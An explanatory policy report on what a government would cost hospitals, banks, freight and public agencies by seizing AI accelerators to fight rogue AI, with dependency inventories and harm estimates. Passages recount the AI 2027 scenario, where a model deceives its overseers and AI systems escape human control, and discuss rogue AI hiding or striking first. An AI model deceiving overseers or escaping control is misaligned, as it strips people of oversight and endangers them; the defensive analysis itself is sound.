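# The cost of taking AI computing capacity from hospitals, banks and other critical services in a crisis

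## Why defense and critical services would compete for the same AI capacity

AI computing capacity is the world's stock of chips designed to train and run AI models, plus the data centers that house them. Companies own almost all of it and rent it to customers, including hospitals, banks, freight firms and public agencies. In a severe emergency, such as an attack by AI systems outside anyone's control, a government might want a large part of that capacity for defense. It could run its own models on those chips to search networks for intruders, repair vulnerable software and predict the attacker's next move. No government has yet redirected AI capacity for this purpose.

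An official who had to find AI capacity for defense in a crisis would need the chips within days, which rules out most of the ordinary ways of getting them. New data centers take years to build, and the wait for electrical transformers alone is more than two years, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*. Chips that have already shipped from the factory still have to be installed, which took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months in early 2025 and some weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Renting is quicker, but the same article describes tight supply and a rise of about 30% in hourly prices in 2026, so there is probably little idle capacity to rent.

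The US government also has little AI capacity of its own to fall back on. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told congressional leaders that the government had underinvested in AI capacity and suggested a reserve like the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. OpenAI supplies models to the government and has an interest in how much it invests. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also found that the share of capacity held by governments and universities had shrunk.

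The remaining option is capacity that others are already using. The United States has plenty of it within reach, since almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were there in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

### What an accelerator does, and what it does not hold

Most of the arithmetic in an AI model can run in parallel. Accelerators are chips that do a great many of these calculations at once, and common examples are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The ordinary processors found in office servers are much more flexible for other work, but they run AI models far more slowly.

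Analysts add up different accelerators by converting them into H100-equivalents, a unit based on the peak speed of one Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) points out that the speed at which a chip can read its memory is a more direct measure of how well it answers requests. Two fleets with the same total in H100-equivalents may therefore serve quite different numbers of users.

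Accelerators do two main jobs, training and inference. Training produces or improves a model. A large run can occupy thousands of chips for months, but nobody outside the developer is waiting on it from hour to hour. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, usually while a person or program waits for the result, such as a doctor who wants a consultation written up or a bank's software that needs a fraud score before it releases a payment.

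The company that owns an accelerator is often not the company that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from cloud providers such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center of about 300,000 H100-equivalents that its competitor xAI had built for itself. A hospital may be two or three contracts further removed, buying from a software firm that buys from the AI developer, so the data center's owner may not know that the hospital uses its computers.

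Shared hosting complicates matters further because one chip may process requests from an emergency department and from a teenager writing an essay at the same time. Dean divides the 17.8 terabytes of memory on a projected 2027 inference chip into 5 for the model, 1.8 for miscellaneous purposes, and 11 for the working memory of requests in progress, which is enough for about 440 at a time. The chip reads the model once for each step and advances all 440 requests together, which makes the service cheap.

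An official who takes a chip to stop the homework therefore stops the hospital's requests too. To spare the hospital, the provider has to reject the homework before it reaches the hardware, then pack the remaining requests onto fewer chips. If a tenth of the requests on a hundred such chips deserved protection, the provider could in principle serve them from ten chips and give up the other ninety. It would need to know which requests to protect, and it would want to keep some extra chips for busy hours.

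Patient records and bank ledgers sit on storage drives, and ordinary processors look them up and update them. If a government took every accelerator in the country but left the ordinary servers, the networks and the power supply alone, a nurse could still open a chart and a bank could still post a payment. The functions that call on an AI model would stop, such as note-writing tools, fraud scores and chatbots that book appointments. Each of these has some kind of fallback, and much of the harm depends on how good it is.

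Accelerators and ordinary servers are not completely separate. A poorly written records system can hang until the model replies, so losing the model would freeze the records too. The two kinds of hardware can also share a building and a power feed, and every accelerator needs ordinary processors beside it to supply it with data. An order to hand over "data centers" would therefore take much more than an order to hand over accelerators alone.

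Confusing general cloud capacity with AI accelerators leads to bad estimates of harm. On October 20, 2025, a fault at an Amazon Web Services data center in northern Virginia disrupted banking, logistics and government operations. The Foreign Policy Research Institute counts more than 6.5 million website outages. The fault showed how many unrelated services can depend on one provider's site, and the institute adds that the Pentagon's own cloud network runs on the same commercial power and server backbones as industry. But the institute treats computing capacity as a single thing, and the outage hit general cloud services. A government that took only accelerators would leave most of those services running, so the October figures are a poor measure of the damage requisition would do.

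### What a government has on paper and what it can use

The damage from taking an accelerator is the value of the work it would have done if the government had left it where it was. Rental price is a poor measure of that value, because a developer training a slightly better image generator and a hospital group drafting discharge letters may pay the same hourly price for the same accelerator.

Suppose a small country has 1,000 H100-equivalents within its borders. This is its nominal compute, all the capacity the government could reach on paper. Of these, 200 are at sites too small or too poorly secured for defense work, and 100 run critical services with no workable fallback. Another 100 run services that staff can keep going by hand for two weeks before they are exhausted and need the capacity back. If the crisis may last for months, this last group can't be counted either, which leaves 600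 H100-equivalents and a mobilizable fraction of 60%.

The opportunity cost still varies within the 600 units, even when the government gains the same amount of capacity. Taking fifty units from a training run for a week might delay a product by a week, while taking fifty from a tax office's document reader for the same week means late refunds.

The mobilizable fraction also depends on how much harm officials will tolerate. They could physically take even the 100 units that have no fallback if they judged that the attack threatened more harm than losing those units would cause, and in a grave enough emergency they might be right.

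### The compute transfer in *AI 2027*

The best-known description of a government moving AI capacity by order is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), which describes month by month how AI systems take over AI research and escape human control. In the "slowdown" branch, one of its two endings, the leading American developer, called OpenBrain, shuts down its most capable model after finding that it has been deceiving its overseers. The shutdown delays OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival closes the gap.

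In November 2027 of that branch, the US president responds with the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. The president uses it to effectively shut down the advanced AI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their capacity to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI capacity rises from 20% to 50%.

In the scenario, the United States has 70% of world capacity, but according to a footnote to this passage, only 50% of world capacity is easy to bring together. The other 20 points are scattered in small clusters, run critical applications, or are too hard to gather and secure. This implies that about 71% of US capacity could be mobilized easily. The footnote does not divide the 20 points among those causes, so it is unclear how much is excluded because it serves hospitals and other critical services,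 and how much because of its location.

Applying the 71% to an emergency defense would be a mistake. The companies in the story consent to the transfer, and their leaders bring no lawsuits, accept token payments and get seats in the merged organization. According to an earlier footnote, the transfer would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if they resisted. OpenBrain also wants the capacity for research, to stay ahead of China, and has months to absorb it. When officials in the scenario plan for an AI that "goes rogue", they agree on an emergency shutdown system for suspicious data centers but don't plan to transfer capacity, so redirecting commercial capacity to fight such an AI goes beyond what the scenario describes.

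The transfer mostly displaces research by rival companies. Dean, whose forecast accompanies the scenario, projects that the leading developer will spend 13–20% of its capacity on serving customers during 2027, with most of the rest going to training, generating training data and experiments. The projection covers only the leader, but if the same shares held at the five companies that lose their chips, at least four-fifths of the loss would fall on their own development work.

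The remainder is still large. Dean expects the world to have 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and the transfer moves 30% of world capacity, so 13% to 20% of the transferred capacity would be 4 to 6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. Some of those customers would presumably be hospitals and banks, but the account of the transfer refers to such users only in that one phrase about critical applications.

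The scenario carries little weight as a proposal. *AI 2027* presents its slowdown branch as a forecast, not a recommendation, and does not endorse many of the actions in it. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a reviewer who admired the work as a whole thought this ending relied on "wildly optimistic miracles", but was criticizing the ending in general, not the transfer in particular. The same team has since published a plan it does recommend, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, relies on a verified agreement between the United States and China. Real disputes over AI involving the Defense Production Act have not come any closer to a transfer of chips. When the Pentagon threatened to use the law against Anthropic in February 2026, the dispute was over military use of the company's models, according to ExoBrain's *weekly AI news* (2026).

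### Does a large share of compute help if society is using it?

People who think defenders would win a conflict with rogue AI often start from the defenders' share of the world's resources. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. Suppose the humans split into 99 groups, each holding 1% and each as good at gaining influence as the AI. There is no reason for any group to do worse than the AI, so humanity as a whole should keep about 99%. Christiano credits the argument to Jessica Taylor. It covers resources of every kind over the long run, but it can also be applied to computing capacity in a crisis. Defenders have to obey the law, check that their own AI systems are trustworthy, and guard everything while the attacker picks a target. A large enough advantage in capacity might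 make up for these handicaps.

The opposing view is that much of this capacity is not available for defense because people already depend on it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose AI as already useful in healthcare, education and scientific research, though rates of use are very uneven. Even *AI 2027* leaves more than a quarter of American capacity in its existing uses. A rogue AI has no hospitals or businesses to keep running, so it can use every chip it controls for the attack, whereas someone loses the use of each chip that a government redirects.

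Both views can be partly right, as the small country above shows. Suppose that rogue systems control 20 H100-equivalents. On paper, the government has 50 times as many. Its advantage falls to 30 to 1 if the mobilizable fraction is 60%, and to 5 to 1 if it is 10%. If the defenders' handicaps mean that they need ten units for every one the attacker has, they have enough at 60% but too little at 10%. So the disagreement is largely about the sizes of the handicap and the mobilizable fraction. *AI 2027* gives a figure for the fraction but does not derive it.

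Some objections to Christiano's share argument would remain however much capacity defenders had. The argument requires that defenders can copy whatever the attacker does, but some of what an attacker might do is not worth copying or cannot be copied in time. A rogue AI can hide, strike first, or start an epidemic that harms people and leaves software untouched. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a sceptical essay, describes the share argument as treating the conflict as "just a numbers game" and questions whether anyone should rely on it. Extra capacity would also be of little use if it arrived on the fourth day and the decisive events took only hours.

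The defenders' position may also weaken over a longer period. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that there will be no buffer period between the arrival of expert-level AI and its wide use in high-stakes settings, since many companies in many countries are deploying AI as they develop it. If that is right, the share of AI capacity that a government could redirect to defense will tend to fall as services come to rely on AI and let their fallbacks decay. Total capacity has been growing fast enough to offset much of this decline. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI capacity tripled in 2025. If it tripled again while the share halved, a government could redirect 50% more capacity than before, but it would gain on the attacker only if the attacker's own capacity grew by less than 50%.

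## Finding out which critical services run on the capacity

An official who wants to spare critical services has to know which of them use the accelerators. Since data center owners often don't know, the official would have to start from the other end and put six questions to the people who run each service:

1. Does the service use accelerators at all?
2. Whose accelerators are they?
3. Does a decision have to wait for the AI's answer?
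4. How long can that decision wait?
5. What is the fallback, and how long can staff keep it going?
6. Does any software that the service buys call an AI model on the service's behalf?

Much of what people call AI runs on ordinary processors and is unaffected when a government takes accelerators. An order addressed to cloud providers also doesn't cover a tool that runs on a chip in the hospital's own server room. Asking about accelerators and who owns them therefore rules out many services early. The question about bought-in software comes last because it often changes the answer to the first question. Staff may say in good faith that they don't use accelerators when one of their suppliers does.

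### Hospitals

The figures for US hospitals are unusually detailed. Each year the American Hospital Association sends hospital chief executives a survey and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's computer systems fill it in. In 2024, 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI built into their electronic patient records (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Predictive AI estimates how likely something is, such as a patient developing sepsis. Generative AI, which produces new text such as a draft doctor's note, was much less common, at 31.5%.

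Both figures come from the same 2024 survey. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) calculated the second in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. They used answers from 2,174 hospitals, about half of the country's nonfederal acute care hospitals, and weighted the answers to represent the rest. They counted only language models built into the records system, so a hospital whose doctors used a separate note-writing app would not have counted.

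The 2025 survey also covered tools outside the records system, so its totals aren't comparable with the previous year's figures. Richwine and colleagues found that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI, 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. Within the records system, 61% used generative AI, roughly double the 31.5% of a year earlier, and 57% used predictive AI, apparently down from 71%. Hospitals probably didn't remove their risk scores. The questions changed between the two years, and the analysts treated "don't know" answers differently, so a gap of ten points or so may mean very little.

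Surveys from 2026 are smaller. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports that 75% of 120 US health systems use at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. But *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) describes the same 75% as systems that have adopted AI or plan to. Garewal also cites a Deloitte report in which about 30% of health systems run generative AI at scale in selected areas and only 2% run it throughout the organization, so a hospital that says it uses AI may have it in only one clinic.

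These percentages are a poor guide to who needs accelerators. The 2025 survey form gives APACHE IV as an example of a predictive model. APACHE IV is a formula that uses measurements such as age and blood pressure to estimate an intensive care patient's risk of dying, and an ordinary processor can calculate it almost instantly. Many newer risk scores are larger but still need little or no accelerator time. So although 70% of hospitals use AI to predict how inpatients will fare, many could probably keep doing so without accelerators.

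Note-writing tools, which 73% of hospitals use, need more computing power because they turn a recorded conversation into text and then have a language model write it up. Tools that help interpret medical images, used by 55% of hospitals, may also need accelerators, though these can be on the hospital's premises or in a supplier's cloud.

### One hospital, tool by tool

Suppose that an invented hospital with 250 beds has six AI tools. After some digging, its answers might look like this.

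| Tool | Accelerators, and whose | What waits, and for how long | Fallback | Hidden supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis risk score | None | A nurse's decision to call a doctor; under an hour | Nurses check vital signs against a chart | None |
| Stroke alert on brain scans | One, in the hospital's server room | A decision on treatment; minutes | The on-call radiologist reads scans without an alert | None |
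| Note-writing | A cloud provider's | Usually nothing until the end of the shift | Doctors type their notes | An AI developer that rents from the cloud provider |
| Discharge summaries | A cloud provider's | A bed for the next patient; a few hours | Doctors write the summaries | An AI developer, through the records system |
| Billing codes | A cloud provider's | Payment from insurers; days | Clerks assign the codes | An AI developer, through the records system |
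| Appointment chatbot | A cloud provider's | A patient's booking; hours | A telephone line | An AI developer, through the chatbot company |

An order to cloud providers would leave this hospital's two most urgent tools running. It would stop the other four, of which discharge summaries have the tightest deadline. A neighboring hospital with the same six tools could be much worse off if its stroke alert ran in the supplier's cloud, so the official can't use one table for every hospital.

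The official should treat the fallback column with some suspicion, because almost any manager can write "staff do it by hand". The official should also ask when staff last did it by hand, and how many of the people who know how are on shift at night. Doctors may be able to manage without note-writing tools. Garewal cites a study of 1,800 clinicians in which the tools saved about 16 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of patient care, and most doctors could presumably work the extra 16 minutes for a while. Going back to staffed telephone lines would be harder if the hospital laid off its operators when it bought the chatbot.

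### Dependence hidden inside other software

The hospital's managers could easily have left the discharge summaries off the list, because the tool that writes them was added in an update to a records system the hospital had already bought. According to Richwine and colleagues, 67% of hospitals that use AI for this task get the tool only from their records supplier, as do 77% of those that use AI to draft messages to patients. The contract may not mention the AI developer whose model writes the text.

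Software that a hospital develops itself can also depend on a commercial model. About half of the hospitals with AI reported that they had developed some of it themselves. Richwine and colleagues think this mostly means adapting commercial models, for example by writing prompts for them. If so, most of these tools would stop working whenever the commercial models did.

One way to trace these chains in American healthcare is through privacy contracts. A company that handles patient data for a hospital must sign a contract to protect it, and must sign a similar one with any subcontractor that handles the data. The note-writing company should therefore have a signed agreement with its AI developer, and the developer with its cloud provider. The hospital holds only the first contract, so the official would have to ask each company for the next.

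Critical services are also easier to trace where a few suppliers dominate the market. In *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, Yang and Graetz (2026) found that 62.6% of hospitals using Epic, the largest American supplier of patient records, had note-writing AI in June 2025. Three products (DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor) made up more than 80% of installations, so an official could learn where most of that work runs by calling three companies instead of 1,744 hospitals. The adoption figure may be too high, because Yang and Graetz counted every hospital in a group as an adopter if the group had installed a tool or was installing one.

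Identifying critical services from the AI developer's records is harder. The developer knows which companies send it requests and how many arrive each hour. But if a software company sells the same writing tool to emergency departments and cosmetic surgeons, all of its requests may arrive under one account, and the developer would have to read them to tell the two apart. Contracts with customers who have sensitive data often restrict this. The software company could instead send requests from critical services through a separate account. Setting this up is normally a modest job, but it is risky during a cyberattack, so a government that expects to need the distinction should ask for it in advance.

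### Banks

Three-quarters of UK financial firms were using AI in 2024 and another 10% planned to start within three years, according to a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). These figures are two years old, and the regulators scheduled a new survey for 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

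Foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, made up only 17% of the uses that firms reported in 2024. The other 83% presumably included many smaller models that ordinary processors can run. The share of foundation models has probably grown since. The count also doesn't reflect the size of each use, so a chatbot that answers a million customers counts the same as one that answers ten employees.

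Fraud screening is the bank's most urgent use of AI. A card payment has to go through or fail within seconds, so the software must score it almost at once. Many fraud models are small enough to run on ordinary processors. A bank whose model needs an accelerator can fall back on fixed rules, such as blocking large payments to new recipients. Checks for money laundering can often wait longer because analysts review many of the alerts afterwards.

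A bank can do without AI for customer service for minutes or hours if it still has enough people to answer the phones. Programmers who use AI to write code can usually put off a new feature, but they may need the tool urgently when a fault stops payments. Banks also use AI for their own cybersecurity, one of the areas where firms saw the greatest benefits in 2024, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. During an attack by rogue AI, moving that capacity to another defender would weaken the bank's own defences.

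Banks depend on outside suppliers for AI more than they used to. Third parties provided a third of AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022, according to Financial Reporter. *BoE/FCA*, a summary of the same survey by the law firm CMS, puts the three most common suppliers at 73% of the cloud providers that firms named and 44% of the model providers. As with hospital notes, an official could therefore reach many banks' AI through a few companies, but one badly targeted order could also disrupt many banks at once.

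### Freight and government

Freight appears to have no counterpart to the hospital survey, so an official would have to start by examining what each task runs on. Route planning is mostly a mathematical search for a cheap set of trips, and ordinary processors have done it for decades. Forecasts of next month's demand often come from fairly small models, and a company can use last week's forecast for a few days. Losing accelerators is unlikely to do much direct harm to either task, although a dispatcher may now give instructions to the route planner through a language model that does need them.

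Customs paperwork is more exposed. Software can read an invoice, suggest the tariff code for each item and draft the declaration, and the goods can't clear the border until someone files it. A human broker has plenty of time to do this work for a container still ten days out at sea, but not for a truck of fresh fish at a land border. The inventory should also include the customs agency, because its screening software may be down while the importer's tools are working.

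Much of the work of paying benefits and collecting taxes is applying fixed rules to records, which ordinary processors handle. Government agencies are more likely to use AI to read scanned documents, answer questions from the public and flag suspicious claims. An agency can usually postpone flagging claims, but it may not be able to postpone reading documents if a family's first payment depends on them.

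The US government already has a partial inventory. A 2020 executive order requires most federal agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, but it excludes defense and national security systems. The armed forces also use commercial models, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed, so an official who took an AI developer's capacity for defense purposes without consulting the military could cut off soldiers or intelligence analysts. Secrecy rules may keep those users out of the general inventory, so someone with the right clearance might have to check the list of accelerators before any order goes out.

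### What financial regulators can already see

European financial regulators have the nearest thing to an existing inventory. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Using templates published on EUR-Lex, each firm must enter whether each function is critical, how many hours it has to restore the function after a failure, and whether losing it would have a low, medium or high impact. For suppliers that support critical functions, the firm must also enter how hard they would be to replace and whether it has an exit plan.

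Firms must also list the subcontractors that a critical function relies on, ranked by their position in the supply chain. If a bank buys fraud screening from a software company that uses an AI developer's model, the software company has rank 1 and the developer has rank 2. The cloud provider that rents accelerators to the developer might have rank 3. A well-kept register would therefore show much of the dependence that is hard to find in hospitals, but it would omit the chains behind functions that the bank doesn't consider critical.

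But the register has no field showing whether a service is AI. Firms choose from 19 types of technology service, and CMS's *EU's final ITS version extends the scope of ICT services* lists three types of cloud service among them but none for AI. Firms would probably record a language model as software-as-a-service, the same category as an online payroll system. They also don't enter how much computing they use. The closest field is yearly spending on each supplier, and the figure for Microsoft could combine AI with email and spreadsheets.

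Anyone using the register in a hurry could also misread the recovery times. Firms enter "1" for anything under an hour, so a payment function that must be back in two minutes looks the same as one that can wait fifty. They enter "0" if they have never set a recovery time, so an official who sorted the functions by urgency would see those ones first.

The answers about replacing suppliers have a deeper flaw, because they may hold only when a single supplier fails by accident. A bank may call its AI supplier "easily substitutable" because it could move to a competitor within a day. If the government takes capacity from every large supplier at once, the competitor will have no room either, so the official should count only fallbacks that work without any outside accelerators.

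European authorities use the registers to choose which technology suppliers to oversee directly. They assess how many critical functions rely on a supplier and how easily firms could replace it, according to EIOPA's *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The November 2025 list names 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* reports. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) points out that some other suppliers arguably meet the criteria too. The registers are much more useful to officials than the list, because officials already know that banks depend on suppliers such as Google Cloud.

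The UK's critical third parties regime also works supplier by supplier. The Treasury designated four cloud providers in July 2026 (Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) and five more companies in November, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. The regulators oversee only particular services to the financial sector, so they would have no reason to learn about a hospital that uses the same data center.

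The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* describes a power to gather information from designated companies about their services to the financial sector, but it mentions no duty to record AI workloads. Regulators could probably use this power to ask Amazon or Google which critical financial services call AI models and how many accelerators those services occupy.

Even in finance, then, officials would have to add the AI part of the inventory themselves. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), which brings together financial authorities from many countries, says their monitoring of AI is still at an early stage. These authorities lack an agreed definition of AI and have trouble judging which AI services are critical, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption*.

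### From adoption figures to accelerator-hours

An official with a complete list of users would still not know how much capacity those users need. Adoption surveys count institutions, so a hospital that uses AI for a few notes a day counts the same as one that uses it for everything.

Yang and Graetz's figures allow a rough estimate of the computing that note-writing uses. The median hospital with a note-writing tool had about 131,000 outpatient visits and 32,000 inpatient days a year. If the tool writes one note for each visit and each inpatient day, it writes about 163,000 notes a year. If each note takes ten seconds on one accelerator, which is a guess, the hospital uses about 450 accelerator-hours a year, equivalent to one accelerator running for 19 days.

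If 73% of the country's roughly 4,400 nonfederal acute care hospitals were like this one, their notes would together occupy about 165 accelerators on average. The real number could easily be ten times higher, because newer models may use more computation for each note and clinics are busiest at the same hours. Even 1,650 accelerators would be about 0.01% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. A service that most hospitals use can therefore need so little capacity that a government gives up little by leaving it alone, provided that someone can separate its requests from the rest.

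A survey of which hospitals use AI can also understate how much capacity a hospital uses. A teaching hospital that trains an imaging model on 64 accelerators for a month uses about 46,000 accelerator-hours, a hundred times what the median hospital uses for its notes in a year, but each counts as one hospital in the survey. An official who exempted every accelerator that serves a hospital would protect this training run, even though the researchers could probably pause it without affecting any patient.

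How much people need a service also depends on the hour and the date. A stroke alert may add little at noon, when several radiologists are at work, but a lot at three in the morning, when one is on call for the whole region. A tax agency's document reader gets little use in summer and heavy use in the week before the filing deadline. A freight company can do without its customs software until an hour before the ship's paperwork is due. An inventory taken on a Sunday afternoon would show all of these services as nearly idle, so the official should also record the hours and dates when people can't do without each one.

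## Estimating the harm to patients

Once officials know which hospital tools use the accelerators, they can estimate what patients would lose by eviction, which means removing a job from the accelerators it uses so that another can run there. A simple formula gives a rough answer for each tool:

Harm = people served per hour × hours lost × added harm per person without the AI × share that no fallback covers

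The people served are the patients whose care the tool affects, usually far fewer than everyone in the building. The hours lost run from the eviction until the tool is working again or something as good has replaced it. The added harm per person is how much worse off the average patient would be if the tool were unavailable and nothing replaced it. The last term removes the patients whom staff or older software can still look after. The result might be measured in deaths for one tool and in postponed appointments for another, so officials shouldn't add the results.

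Suppose a hospital group uses AI to write discharge summaries for ten patients an hour and loses the tool for a day, which affects 240 patients. If 2% of patients without a summary suffer a medication error, and doctors write 90% of the summaries themselves, the estimate is 240 × 0.02 × 0.1, or about half an error. Both percentages are guesses, and for most tools officials will have to guess at least one of the numbers in the estimate.

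An official can easily count the fallback twice. Most measurements of added harm come from trials that compare a tool with usual care, or from real outages in which staff worked on paper. Those measurements already include the fallback, so the last term should be 1. Entering 0.1 instead would give a tenth of the harm that the evidence supports.

### When a hospital loses all its computers

A ransomware attack, which locks computers until the victim pays, can disable a hospital's patient records, imaging and medication systems together. Losing AI computing capacity should leave most of these running. The harm from ransomware is therefore a reasonable upper bound on the harm to patients when a hospital loses only its AI.

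Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, matched ransomware attacks on US hospitals to claims data from Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. They found that the number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38%.

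The effect of an attack on patients is hard to isolate because attacked hospitals are not typical. In 2019, 3.1% of Medicare patients at these hospitals died there, compared with 2.7% at similar hospitals in the same states. Neprash and colleagues therefore also compared them with hospitals that criminals attacked at least five weeks later, which were the same sort of hospital but still had working computers. Nothing in a hospital's recent record, such as its admissions or death rate, predicted when in the year it would be attacked, so the timing seems close to random.

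People in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than the average admission, because patients with minor problems have already gone home. To account for this, the researchers measured the gap in death rates between patients who were in hospital when an attack began and those whose stays had ended before it. They then measured the same gap at hospitals that had not yet been attacked, and attributed to ransomware only the amount by which the gap was wider at the attacked hospitals.

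The increase was 14.0 deaths per 1,000 patients, or 38% of the average death rate of 36.4 per 1,000 in this comparison. A comparison with similar hospitals in the same state gave 12.7 extra deaths per 1,000 on an average of 37.4, or 34%. The standard errors are large, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 extra deaths per 1,000. The estimate also applies to older patients. A maternity hospital, where few patients die, would presumably have far fewer extra deaths.

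How much life these patients lost is somewhat uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers found no similar rise when they counted deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Some of the patients who died in the hospital might have died within weeks anyway, although deaths over a longer period are also harder to tie to an attack. Paubox's *Study ties hospital ransomware to 38% mortality increase* reports another early estimate, a total of 42 to 67 Medicare deaths from 2016 to 2021. Even if that estimate is too low, it shows that a large percentage rise can mean a modest number of deaths when few hospitals are affected.

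Most of the patients whom an attacked hospital couldn't take went elsewhere. *Drop in ED visits, admissions seen in hospitals targeted by ransomware* (Gotkine, 2024) summarizes a study of eight attacks in California, which found that emergency visits fell by about 8% at the attacked hospitals in the first week and rose by as much as 7.1% at nearby ones. Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths at neighboring hospitals, so these seem to have coped. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* found that first-week admissions fell by 14.7% at rural hospitals and 16.9% at urban ones, but rural patients may have fewer alternatives, since the next hospital may be an hour's drive away.

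If a government took accelerators from every large cloud provider, neighboring hospitals would lose the same AI tools. They would still have their beds, staff and records, so they could take some extra patients.

### A brief outage at many hospitals

An accident in July 2024 came closer to a nationwide loss. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The effects on hospitals ranged from little or nothing to delayed procedures and diverted ambulances, according to the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024). Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, lost access to its records and scheduling tools. It canceled all non-urgent visits that day but kept emergency care open, as TechTarget's *Global IT outage forces hospitals to cancel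 appointments* reports.

In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the disruption from outside the hospitals using internet scans, which send a request to a public address and record whether anything responds. Of 2,232 hospitals, 759 (34%) had at least one service that stopped responding around the time of the faulty update. The researchers counted 1,098 such services and identified 239 as patient-facing.

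Scanning doesn't depend on a hospital's willingness to admit to a problem. But it detects only services that are visible from the internet, so it would miss a crashed computer at a nurses' station. It also can't distinguish a service that CrowdStrike's update broke from one that was down for maintenance. Above all, it can't show whether an outage harmed patients. The scan would look the same whether the nurses had paper copies of everything they needed or had nothing.

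The CrowdStrike figures therefore can't be used to estimate the added harm per person. They are more useful for estimating how many hospitals one fault can reach, but the comparison is still loose, because the fault hit ordinary Windows computers, which an order to take accelerators would leave in place.

### When a hospital loses its note-writing tool

The lower bound comes from note-writing tools, the most common kind of hospital AI that clearly needs accelerators. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic medical centers, of whom 1,809 received such a tool between 2023 and 2025. Those with the tool saved the 16 minutes of documentation per eight hours of patient care mentioned earlier and saw about one extra patient every two weeks, a rise of 1.7%.

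These gains are averages over everyone who had access, including people who hardly used the tool. Only 32% used it for more than half of their visits, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. Those who used it for at least half saved 27 minutes, so they would lose more time without it. All of them worked in outpatient clinics, and at four of the five centers they had chosen to take part. The time savings could be quite different for a doctor on a busy ward.

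The study measured the effect of introducing the tools, and removing them might not just reverse that effect. A doctor who has had the tool for two years may have got used to a fuller schedule. But even if the loss were twice the gain, it would amount to about half an hour more typing and one fewer visit a week. That would seriously harm few patients over a period of weeks, so the lower bound for deaths is close to zero.

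### Tools that affect treatment

Other tools influence which patients doctors treat and how quickly. The strongest evidence for imaging AI comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. In a trial at four stroke centers, software that spotted blocked arteries on brain scans helped doctors remove clots about 11 minutes sooner. The trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better as a result.

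How long a patient can wait varies greatly between these tools. A screening program can postpone appointments for a few weeks, probably with little effect on most women. Stroke patients can't wait, because their brain cells keep dying during even an 11-minute delay.

The trial with the most direct evidence on deaths tested an AI that reads heart traces and warns doctors about patients at high risk of dying. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) covered 15,965 hospital patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of those whose doctors received the warnings had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference is about 7 deaths per 1,000 patients, half the ransomware figure, from a single tool. The result only just reached statistical significance, and the true reduction in the risk of death could be as small as 1% or as large as 30%.

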